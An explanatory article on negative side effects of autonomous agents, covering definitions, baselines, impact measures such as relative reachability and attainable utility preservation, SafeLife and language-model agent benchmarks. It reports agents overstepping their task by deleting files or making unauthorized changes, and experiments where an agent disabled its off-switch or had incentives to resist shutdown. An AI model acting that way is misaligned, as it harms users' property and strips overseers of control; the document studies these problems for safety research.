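# Negative side effects of autonomous agents: how to recognise them and tell them from misalignment, attacks and unavoidable harm

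## What a negative side effect is

In AI research, a negative side effect is an unwanted change that an autonomous agent causes while carrying out a task, and that the task does not require. For example, a delivery robot might scratch a corridor wall on its way to the right door, or a software assistant might delete unrelated files while tidying a folder. Both agents complete their tasks, so a test that measures only task completion will miss the damage.

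Much AI safety research on negative side effects attributes them to an incomplete model of the agent's environment. Similar-looking damage can also come from an agent that pursues the wrong goal, an attacker, or a task that nobody could have done without causing harm. Anyone judging an unwanted outcome needs to distinguish these causes because they require different fixes.

### The box and the rug

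*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box from one place in a room to another as quickly as possible. The fastest route crosses a rug. The robot's designers gave it everything it needs to find that route but overlooked how pushing the box over the rug would affect the rug, so the robot takes the route and dirties the rug.

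The robot is an *agent*, a system that chooses a sequence of actions to achieve a goal without step-by-step human direction. Its *environment* is everything its actions can affect, including the rug, whether or not the robot represents it. Its *model* is what it represents about the room and about what counts as success. Its *objective* is the quantity it optimises, here the time to reach the goal. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state the robot might be in, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

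The paper models the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of sequential decisions under uncertainty. A state describes the situation as the model represents it, such as which square of the floor the robot is on and whether it is pushing the box. Actions are the moves available to the robot. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state, so a push might work nine times in ten and slip the tenth. Rewards assign a number to each action in each state. For a robot in a hurry, each move might have a reward of −1 to represent the time it takes. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the robot's earlier path. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward.

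Suppose the robot's straight route takes 10 moves, three of them over the rug, and a detour takes 14. The robot's model counts only moves, so the robot takes the straight route and dirties the rug. Suppose also that the owner rates the harm at 5 for each move over the rug, which is the penalty for mild damage that Saisubramanian and colleagues use in their simulations. The straight route then does 15 units of harm and the detour none, and an owner who cares about the rug would happily wait four moves longer. The robot calculated correctly, but its model didn't include the harm to the rug.

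A better planner would not have helped, since it would only have found the straight route more reliably. More generally, even an optimal policy can produce side effects when the reward function is incomplete (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*).

### Where the problem comes from

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) described this problem before the current vocabulary existed. In its example, a software robot is ordered to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. The paper proposed giving the planning programs of the time standing constraints, such as never deleting a file that has no copy on tape, and having them refuse any order they could satisfy only by breaking a constraint. This approach prevents only the harms that someone thought to write down.

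*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem for machine learning, where an agent may learn its behaviour from rewards. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but it could also dent the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such harm in advance.

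Amodei and colleagues drew a general claim from this example. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because an environment tends to reflect what the people in it want, and a random change is more likely to make it worse than better. They credited a version of the idea to an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents".

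Deleted files, the problem described in 1994, are now a common complaint. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of AI agents damaging files, found that 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on: 15% involved system files, 14% users' own files, and 13% secrets such as access keys. In 8% of the reports that show whether the user noticed the damage, the user still had not.

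Agents of this kind run on language models and usually have no explicit table of states and rewards, so "model" here means, more loosely, what the agent knows and believes about the situation, including what the user has told it. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, lists underspecified instructions among the known triggers of unintended behaviour. Its example is a request that does not specify which files to delete or rule out deleting critical ones. Like the missing penalty for the rug, this omission leaves the agent without information about what to avoid.

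### The definition in words

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2022), a survey article in *AI Magazine*, defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. The effect must come from the agent's actions, so a rug dirtied by the dog while the robot was at work doesn't count. It must also be additional to the intended effects. If the owner had the box moved into the hall and now regrets it, the box's new position is an intended effect, not a side effect. Finally, the effect must be undesired, because side effects can also be neutral or even welcome, as when the box sweeps up some dust on its way. Amodei and colleagues point out that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

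Programmers use "side effect" in a different sense, and the two are easy to confuse in an incident report. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risk of agents' actions, calls an action "side-effect-bearing" if it changes designated outside systems in a way the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse. Payments, emails and database writes all qualify, including a payment the user asked for, which is an intended effect in the sense used here.

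In the journal paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as "undesired, unmodeled effects" that occur in addition to the intended ones. The added word "unmodeled" can change how a case from the magazine article is classified. In that case, a robot scratches a wall. It observes and represents the scratch, but it does not know that anybody minds, so it makes no effort to avoid the next one. Under the magazine definition, the scratch is a negative side effect because it is unwanted and was not part of the task. Under the journal definition, the answer depends on what "unmodeled" means. If an effect counts as modeled whenever the agent represents it, the scratch is not a negative side effect.

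That strict reading is hard to reconcile with how Saisubramanian and colleagues use the term. In their main box-pushing simulations, the robot's state records what kind of surface it is on, so the model includes the rug and lacks only a penalty for dirtying it. Yet they treat the dirt as a negative side effect throughout. Anand and Saisubramanian likewise describe a robot whose reward function "does not model the undesirability of breaking a vase". "Unmodeled" is therefore best read as covering a missing penalty as well as a missing object, and on that reading both definitions cover the scratch.

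The definitions still differ on an agent whose model includes the damage and the penalty for it, but which does the damage anyway because the task reward outweighs the penalty. The effect is not unmodeled, but it is undesired and additional, so it meets the magazine definition as worded. However, the article goes on to explain negative side effects by gaps in the agent's model and objective. Other researchers do not require the effect to be unmodeled. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines negative side effects by what they do to the agency of other agents in the same environment.

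The wider definition is a more practical starting point for someone judging an outcome. An owner can see that the rug is dirty and say that this is unwelcome without knowing anything about how the robot works. Establishing what the robot's model contained often takes work, so it makes sense to do that afterwards instead of making it part of the definition.

### The formal version

The mathematical definition in the journal paper is based on trajectories. A finite trajectory ζ is a list of state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ). A negative side effect is an event that occurs with probability N(ζ, E) when the agent follows ζ in the environment E.

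The function takes the environment as an input because the same behaviour can be harmless in one home and harmful in another. For the straight route, N is 1 in the room with the rug and 0 in a room with bare boards. N falls between 0 and 1 when the side effect depends on chance. In the magazine article's example, a robot sometimes slips while pushing a box, and one slip in five scratches the wall. N is 0.2 for a trajectory with one slip and 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 for a trajectory with two independent slips.

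Saisubramanian and colleagues measure how bad the event is with a penalty function that is separate from N. The penalty depends on the trajectory, the environment and a parameter for the user's tolerance, so two owners with the same rug and the same robot can have the same N but different penalties. In their account, the agent may not know N at all, but the user can estimate it by observing the agent's actions and their effects.

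The word "unmodeled" appears in the paper's prose but has no counterpart in the formula, which contains no term for the agent's model. The definition also doesn't specify what makes an event undesired, so somebody has to decide which events count before N has any values.

### One action or many

Pushing the box onto the rug dirties the rug immediately. Saisubramanian and colleagues call such a side effect *Markovian*, meaning that one action in one state causes it and it shows at once. The trajectory in N is then a single pair (s₁, a₁), and an investigator can identify the action that caused the damage.

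A *non-Markovian* side effect arises from a sequence of actions. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles. The user may tolerate this occasionally but object if the car keeps doing it. In one version of the example, driving fast through puddles with no pedestrians nearby causes mild harm once it makes up more than a quarter of the trip.

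A fixed penalty per splash cannot represent a user who doesn't mind two splashes on a trip but minds the third. If one splash is harmless, its penalty must be zero, but then the total for three splashes is also zero. The method in the journal paper learns a penalty for each state-action pair from feedback, so it cannot handle harm that isn't a sum of such penalties.

Whether a side effect is Markovian depends on what the agent's state records. If the car's state included a count of fast passes through puddles, the third splash would be one action in one identifiable state, and the problem would become Markovian. This is always possible in principle, because the state can be expanded to include the whole past, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, notes. But the expansion makes the planning problem larger, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that it may make the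 agent's main task intractable.

In office work, an agent might delete a document on Monday, while a backup exists, and then clear out old backups on Tuesday, including that one. Neither deletion alone would have lost the document. An agent that tracks which copies remain could recognise that the second deletion would remove the last one. For an agent that starts each day with no memory of the day before, the loss comes from the two deletions together. A reviewer who reads only Tuesday's log may find nothing wrong.

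### Six questions for an unwanted outcome

A definition helps people recognise a negative side effect, but what to do about one, such as a dirty rug, depends on the answers to six questions. These are best answered in this order.

1. What did the agent change beyond its task? If the rug would have ended up dirty anyway, altering the robot repairs nothing.
2. Was the change unwanted, and by whom? Where nobody minds, there is nothing to fix, and a robot that detours around every rug pays for its caution in time.
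3. What did the agent's model leave out? A missing penalty can come from the owner's feedback. If the robot cannot tell rug from floorboard, feedback works much less well, because the same push draws a complaint in one spot and none in another; Saisubramanian and colleagues found that learning suffered when they removed the surface type from the robot's state. The robot then needs a richer description of the room.
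4. Was the agent misaligned, that is, pursuing something its users or developers do not want? Extra facts about rugs will not cure a conflict over goals. Researchers disagree about whether plain ignorance counts as misalignment, but in the magazine article Saisubramanian and colleagues hold that side effects can occur even when the agent's objective matches the user's.
5. Did an attacker bring the outcome about? The magazine article sets such cases aside. They call for closing the way in, and a penalty for dirty rugs leaves it open.
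6. Could the agent have completed the task without the damage? If rug covers the whole floor, no choice of route will spare it, and further training is wasted effort. The owner can roll up the rug, accept the dirt, or leave the box where it is.

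## Identifying what the agent changed beyond its task

After an agent tidies a shared folder, the folder may contain many changes. Most are part of the tidying. Some come from colleagues who saved their work in the meantime, and a few may be changes the agent made to files it had no reason to touch. Identifying these unneeded changes takes four steps.

1. Write down the intended effects, the changes that the task calls for.
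2. Choose a *baseline*, the state with which to compare the outcome.
3. List the differences between the outcome and the baseline.
4. Strike out the intended effects. What remains are the agent's side effects, whether good, bad or neutral.

It is easy to make the list in step 1 too short. Someone who asks a robot to lift a vase off a conveyor belt so that it doesn't fall off the end wants the vase off the belt and still whole an hour later, so both belong on the list.

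Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Researchers have studied baselines mainly to train agents. They penalise an agent in proportion to how far it has changed its surroundings from the baseline, hoping it learns to leave them alone. A poor baseline makes the agent behave oddly, so investigators can also use these experiments to find each baseline's flaws.

### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began. It is easy to record and works well when only the agent changes anything. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy sushi restaurant to show how it fails elsewhere. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to get to a goal square, which takes the same number of moves whether or not it touches the sushi.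 An eaten dish is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent is penalised for it as a side effect. To avoid the penalty, the agent takes the sushi off the belt. The paper calls this *interference*. An investigator who uses the starting state as the baseline will likewise blame the agent for sushi that the customer ate.

Comparing the outcome with the state had the agent never acted removes this error, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this baseline causes a different problem when the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off the belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays intact. In the experiments, agents collected the reward for rescuing the vase and then put it back on the belt to break.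 This is called *offsetting*, where the agent undoes the benefit of its own task to return to the baseline. Penalties that counted only irreversible losses avoided the problem, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so was not penalised.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action then counts only once, when the agent takes it. After the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safely off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

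Stepwise inaction can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the previous step. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, assuming in both that the agent does nothing more. If this is done just after the drop, the vase breaks only in the future simulated from the actual state, so comparing the two reveals the harm.

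*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that simulating the later effects of each action does not solve. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation predicts this as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalised at that point, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door.

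Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did earlier. But the agent opened the door only to get to the shop, whereas keeping the vase whole was the purpose of the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to the never-acted baseline and relied on the task reward to protect the task's benefits, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment that the vase is whole. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) objected that many tasks have no clear finishing point, and that an agent still earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

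Reviewing a finished run is easier because no agent is learning to exploit the comparison. The never-acted state is the best default baseline for this review. Under it, the agent is not responsible for the eaten sushi but is responsible for the vase by the open door. The rescued vase also counts as a change, but step 4 removes it as an intended effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses the same baseline to score finished runs in its test environment.

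To compare the agent's actions with inaction, the investigator has to reconstruct what would have happened without the agent. In a simulator, this means rerunning the simulation with the agent removed. In an office, it means finding out who else wrote to the folder that afternoon. Inaction is a poor baseline when doing nothing would be disastrous. If a driver stops steering on a winding road, the car will crash, and compared with a crash, coffee spilled over the seats hardly counts as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues give this example against stepwise inaction and suggest following the road as a better baseline. Here, an investigator should ask what a competent driver would have done.

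### Measuring the change

In a list of differences, a moved chair and a burnt chair each count as one entry. Researchers judge how serious each change is by asking what it has made impossible.

The simplest test is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. This treats every irreversible change alike, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred. The test also fails in a puzzle where a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box down wedges it in a corner permanently, while pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. Even after the push to the right, the agent can't return exactly to the starting state, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both pushes therefore get the full penalty, and in the 2018 experiments the agent took the shorter route and wedged the box, whichever baseline the researchers used.

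*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, is the average loss in which states the agent can still reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of possible states. The sum runs over every possible state x. R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. The "max" discards gains in reachability, so the sum counts only losses.

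For example, a room might contain a vase that is whole or broken and a box that is at its start or its goal, giving four possible states. The robot can always move the box back, but nobody can mend the vase once it is broken. The baseline is the state in which the vase is whole and the box is at its start.

| Can the robot still reach this state? | From the baseline | After moving the box | After breaking the vase |
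|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole, box at start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase whole, box at goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase broken, box at start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vase broken, box at goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score (average loss) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Breaking the vase loses two of the four states and scores 0.5. Moving the box scores 0, and doing both scores 0.5. The formula identifies the vase as the source of the side effect without any input specifying that vases matter.

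The formula ignores the box only because moving the box is reversible. It has no list of intended effects, so if the task were to make an omelette, it would also count the broken eggs. In training, the designer handles this by giving the penalty a low enough weight that the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. An investigator instead crosses out the eggs in step 4.

A *discounted* version makes states count for less the longer they take to reach. If the discount is 0.9 per step and each action takes one step, moving the box scores 0.0475 and breaking the vase scores 0.475. This version therefore penalises reversible changes too, though in this example the penalty for moving the box is only a tenth of the penalty for breaking the vase.

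The undiscounted score rises with the amount of damage but soon levels off. In a room with a hundred vases, each broken vase halves the number of states that remain reachable, so one breakage scores 0.5, two score 0.75 and three score 0.875. The last fifty vases together add almost nothing, so the score is better for comparing small accidents than for telling a bad accident from a catastrophe.

*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. It measures how much the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals has changed:

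d(s, s′) = (1/|G|) × Σ |V(s′, g) − V(s, g)|

G is the set of goals, |G| is the number of goals, and V(s, g) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued goal g. Suppose there are two goals, arranging flowers in a whole vase and making a mosaic from the pieces of a broken one. Each gives a reward of 1 when its materials are ready, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. Breaking the vase lowers the value of the flower goal from 1 to 0 and raises that of the mosaic goal from 0.9 to 1. The average absolute change is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55.

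The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch improves its prospects for nearly all of them. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalizing gains also discourages the agent from making improvements.

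Turner and colleagues' training method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, subtracts this penalty from the task reward at each step, using the stepwise baseline:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q(s, a, g) − Q(s, nothing, g)| / scale

Q(s, a, g) is the best the agent could do at goal g after taking action a in state s. The designer sets λ, the weight of the penalty, and the scale keeps the penalty comparable from one state to another. Turner and colleagues tested the method with 30 randomly generated goals in five gridworlds, which are small simulated floors divided into squares. None of the goals involved crates or bystanders, yet the agent behaved as intended in all five gridworlds. The method rests on the idea that most kinds of damage interfere with many goals at once, as spilled paint does with every goal that needs a clean floor.

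The next experiments each changed one design choice. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone. With the never-acted baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch. Each failure appeared where the theory predicted it, which is good evidence for the diagnosis, although the test worlds were built to expose these failures.

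### Future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives a similar measure from the simpler idea that side effects matter because someone may want another task done in the same place afterwards. At the end of its current task, the agent receives a bonus equal to its average success at possible future tasks, each of which is to reach one of the possible states. In the four-state room, an agent that leaves the vase whole can still do all four tasks, so its average without discounting is 1. Breaking the vase leaves only two tasks it can do, which lowers the average to 0.5.

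On its own, this bonus leads to interference. Future tasks might involve the sushi, so the agent has a reason to keep it from the customer. The paper therefore adds an imaginary second agent, which starts each future task from the state the world would be in if the real agent had never acted. If the real agent needs n steps to reach the goal and the imaginary one needs n′, the bonus for that task is γ raised to the larger of n and n′, where γ is the discount. If the customer would have eaten the sushi, the imaginary agent can never complete a task that involves it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in any environment without chance events. In such environments the incentives are the same as under relative reachability.

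In the experiments, the exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects wherever it could run. It ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, in which the agent collects three coins from among three boxes. On that puzzle, a neural-network approximation left 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

Chance events make it harder to identify what the agent changed. Suppose a person walks into the room and one time in ten knocks over a vase. If the agent breaks the vase, it should be blamed only when the person would have missed it. The comparison therefore has to be with what would have happened on that particular occasion, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to compute this outside a simulator.

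### SafeLife and later tests

Gridworlds with one vase each are easy to overfit, so Wainwright and Eckersley built a more complex environment, SafeLife, in 2019. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells. It earns no points for green patterns and isn't told to spare them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. To score side effects, they let each level run for 1,000 steps after the agent finished, did the same for a copy in which the agent never acted, and compared where the green cells tended to be in each.

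In levels without spawners, agents with no penalty caused 35% of the maximum possible side effects when building and 27% when removing. A penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state lowered these figures to 21% and 19% and modestly reduced task performance. Doubling the penalty lowered them to 13% and 10%, but performance fell from 48% to 27% at building and from 76% to 53% at removing.

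The agent interfered on a larger scale in removal levels with spawners. A mild penalty raised the disruption of yellow patterns there from 9% to 91%, because the agent kept destroying new growth to return the board to its starting state.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single goal instead of 30 random goals. A small neural network produced it by compressing the agent's view of the board into one number. They compared the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

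| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about equal |

AUP reduced damage on every task, and on two of them the agent also earned more reward. The size of the reduction is less certain, because in a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with the same default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Turner and colleagues also ran their tests mainly on levels the agents had trained on. On the removal task, an agent with a plain starting-state penalty did less damage than the AUP agent, but it usually earned no reward when spawners were present.

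### Language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that impact measures have stayed in simple environments because they need observable states. Nobody can list every state of a company's email system, for example, or work out which states an agent can reach from which. Work on language-model agents has borrowed only parts of the approach.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Its scoring program does the subtraction in step 4 by extracting every successful change from the agent's log and removing those that the task permits. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and it cancels that meeting and then the whole series. A check that the meeting is gone will pass, but the log will also contain the extra cancellation. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs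 included at least one unauthorized change. Among runs that achieved the user's goal on tasks with an unambiguous request, 4.1% did.

A log also solves much of the baseline problem, because it contains the agent's own changes and not those of colleagues. But it doesn't show the consequences of the agent's changes. SABench also leaves out anything the agent only reads, although reading can do harm. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) describes "trap reads", where reading something removes an option that the agent needs later and cannot recover.

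The other borrowed part is reversibility. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's actions by how far their effects can be undone. An action that another action can fully reverse gets full weight, one that a later action can only compensate for gets less, and one that permanently uses something up gets zero. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) adds a budget and counts an action as reversible only if it can be undone within that budget. If undoing it would exceed the budget, the agent can ask a person before acting. The budget is more useful in an office than a plain yes or no, because restoring many deleted files may be possible in principle but take a week's work.

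Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. *HarvestBench* (2026) shares SafeLife's theme but focuses more on the agent's willingness to avoid harm than on how much the agent changes. It tests whether a language-model agent will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that its task never mentions.

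### What the measures miss

Relative reachability and similar measures face two serious objections. They detect only changes in what the state description includes, and they cannot tell good changes from bad ones.

The four-state room supports the first objection. If the description leaves out the vase, only two states remain, box at start and box at goal, and breaking the vase scores 0. If it distinguishes whole, chipped and broken vases, there are six states, and the same breakage scores 0.67 instead of 0.5. More detail is not always better. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment almost any action changes almost everything in the long run, so a very detailed description makes every action look drastic.

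This severely limits an agent in training, because it has only its own description of the room. An investigator can describe the room independently and include things that the agent's model left out. The investigator should settle the description before anyone computes a score, since the score depends on it.

To illustrate the second objection, Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the total mass of waste. Some reactions produce harmless oxygen and others produce poison. The agent will choose a reaction that yields a little poison over one that yields a lot of oxygen. Adjusting the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or risks releasing poison. The penalty in the vase example has the same flaw, since a priceless antique and an empty jam jar both score 0.5. Malware that an agent happened to delete permanently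 while tidying a folder would also score 0.5.

The measures can take values into account, but the following approaches all require a judgment of what is good or bad, which the measures were meant to avoid. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to states that people care about and learning the weights from human feedback. In AUP, the designer can choose goals that reflect what matters. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) penalizes only changes that the agent estimates to be harmful. Lindner and colleagues describe how to specify those values as an open problem.

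The second objection therefore shows that these measures alone can't detect *negative* side effects. They are still largely useful for answering the first of the six questions, which is only about what the agent changed. An investigator can rank the entries that remain after step 4 by reversibility, starting with those that are hardest to undo, and then has to find out from people whether anyone minds the changes.

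## Judging whether the change was unwanted

Suppose an agent deletes some old drafts while tidying a shared folder. The user is glad to have the space, but a colleague still needed one of the drafts, and the request to "tidy up" didn't mention deleting anything. Whether the deletion was unwanted depends on the standard used. Researchers have used the user's preferences, the interests of everyone the change affects, and what the user authorized. These standards often agree, but each covers some damage that the others don't.

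### The user's preferences

Saisubramanian and colleagues leave the user to judge whether a change was unwanted. Their *penalty function*, R(ζ, E; θ), depends on the trajectory ζ, the environment E and the user's tolerance θ, which takes one of a fixed set of values. The definition doesn't specify how θ changes the penalty, so the user has to supply that information.

Users rarely give the penalty for a side effect as a number. In some of the simulations, the user only approved or disapproved of single actions. The true penalty was 5 for an action with a mild side effect and 10 for one with a severe side effect. A strict user disapproved of both kinds of action, while a lenient user disapproved only of the severe kind. The robot recorded a penalty of 0 for every approved action and 10, the highest penalty in the problem, for every disapproved one. If three moves across a rug each do mild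 damage, the true penalty is 15, but the robot would learn a total penalty of 30 from the strict user and 0 from the lenient one.

A complaint about a dirty rug has the same limitation, since it shows that the owner minds but not how much. It helps to ask what the owner would have given up to keep the rug clean, such as a few minutes' wait.

Silence is even harder to interpret. In another of the simulations, the user watched the robot and stopped any unacceptable action, and the robot treated the rest as acceptable. This is reasonable if the user sees every action and its result, but a user who hasn't opened the folder since the agent tidied it hasn't approved the changes.

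### Inferring preferences from how people left things

Nobody can list all their preferences in advance, and the owner may not be available to ask. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed inferring some preferences from the environment. People have usually lived or worked in a place before a robot arrives, so the state of the place partly reflects what they want. If a room is full of unbroken vases, the people who use it have probably been careful not to break them.

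The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the room for some time before the robot arrived, and that she usually chose actions that served her preferences. It then finds the preferences that make the present state most likely:

w* = the w that maximises p(s₀ | w), where p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(τ | w)

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and w is a set of weights that Alice might place on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. The sum runs over every past trajectory τ that could have ended in s₀.

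Suppose that someone who doesn't care about vases has an even chance of breaking one on each walk across the room, and that someone who does care never breaks one. After Alice has walked across five times, the vase will be whole if she cares, but has only about a 3% chance of being whole if she doesn't. A whole vase is then strong evidence that she cares. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it will be whole either way, so its condition isn't evidence of whether she cares.

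Shah and colleagues built both situations as gridworlds. When the vase stood near Alice's route, the robot walked around it, although its reward covered only reaching the door. When the vase was far from her route, the algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase. Oddly, the robot did better when the algorithm wasn't given Alice's starting point. The algorithm then had to account for every possible starting point, including some from which her shortest path led through the vase.

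In another gridworld, a toy train needs a new battery to keep running, and Alice has already used one of the two available. Relative reachability penalises using the second because it cannot be replaced. Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run, so the robot used the second battery. The algorithm can therefore distinguish some wanted changes from unwanted ones, which relative reachability cannot do on its own.

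*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives an example closer to the robot and the rug. If a carpet is pristine, people must have deliberately avoided walking on it, and the robot can infer that it should avoid it too.

The 2019 algorithm needed a complete description of how the environment works and a hand-chosen list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned models and applied the idea to simulated robot bodies. Its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill after observing a single state from someone performing it. This is progress towards realistic settings, though reproducing a skill is a different problem from working out which damage people would mind.

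An investigator can reason in the same way about an office. If a colleague has kept every draft for years in dated subfolders, they probably want the drafts. A heap of unsorted drafts is weaker evidence, because someone who didn't care about them would also leave them there to avoid the effort of deleting them. The method also misses preferences that people have done nothing to satisfy. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air. People need it, but it is there in spite of their actions, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

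### Other people's interests

Amodei and colleagues suggested that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative *externalities*, an economist's term for costs that fall on people who had no part in a decision. On this view, a change can be unwanted even if the user doesn't mind it, as when a robot splashes a stranger.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, defined negative side effects as those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents, including people. They trained a "considerate" agent by adding a term to its reward when it finishes its task:

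final reward = α₁ × the agent's own reward + γ × α₂ × F(final state)

F measures how well others can do from the state the agent leaves behind, and γ is the usual discount for later rewards. The designer sets the "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂, which weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects. If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else.

The designer also has to choose F. It can be the average outcome for others, the outcome for whoever does worst, or an average that counts losses but not gains. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* compares these options using an example in which several agents want to play with a doll in turn. With the average, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst case, it leaves the doll where the longest walk to it is as short as possible. When only losses count, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving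 the doll would make things worse for one of the others.

Another experiment in the same version shows how large an externality can be when the agent succeeds at its own task. Two agents each need to build a box in a factory with only one key. Each step carries a one-point penalty, and the second agent loses a further 100 points if it cannot finish.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
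|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and spares the second a loss of 90, so a weight just above 1/90 is enough. Letting the second agent go first loses the first agent 8 points and spares the second a loss of 8, so the total stays the same. An owner who looked only at the first agent's work would see a finished box in every case.

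A household robot usually affects people whose abilities differ from its own. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent can still do, which may be a poor guide to what someone else can do. In simulated kitchens where the robot and the next cook had different abilities, Alamdari and colleagues found that the robot sometimes avoided harm better when it considered the cook's abilities than when it considered only its own.

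This standard is hard to apply mainly because people's interests conflict. In one example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, whose owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through it. An agent that gives some weight to the owner's interests takes a longer path. An agent that gives them ten times as much weight spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer path. The fence protects the owner but is a negative side effect for the third agent.

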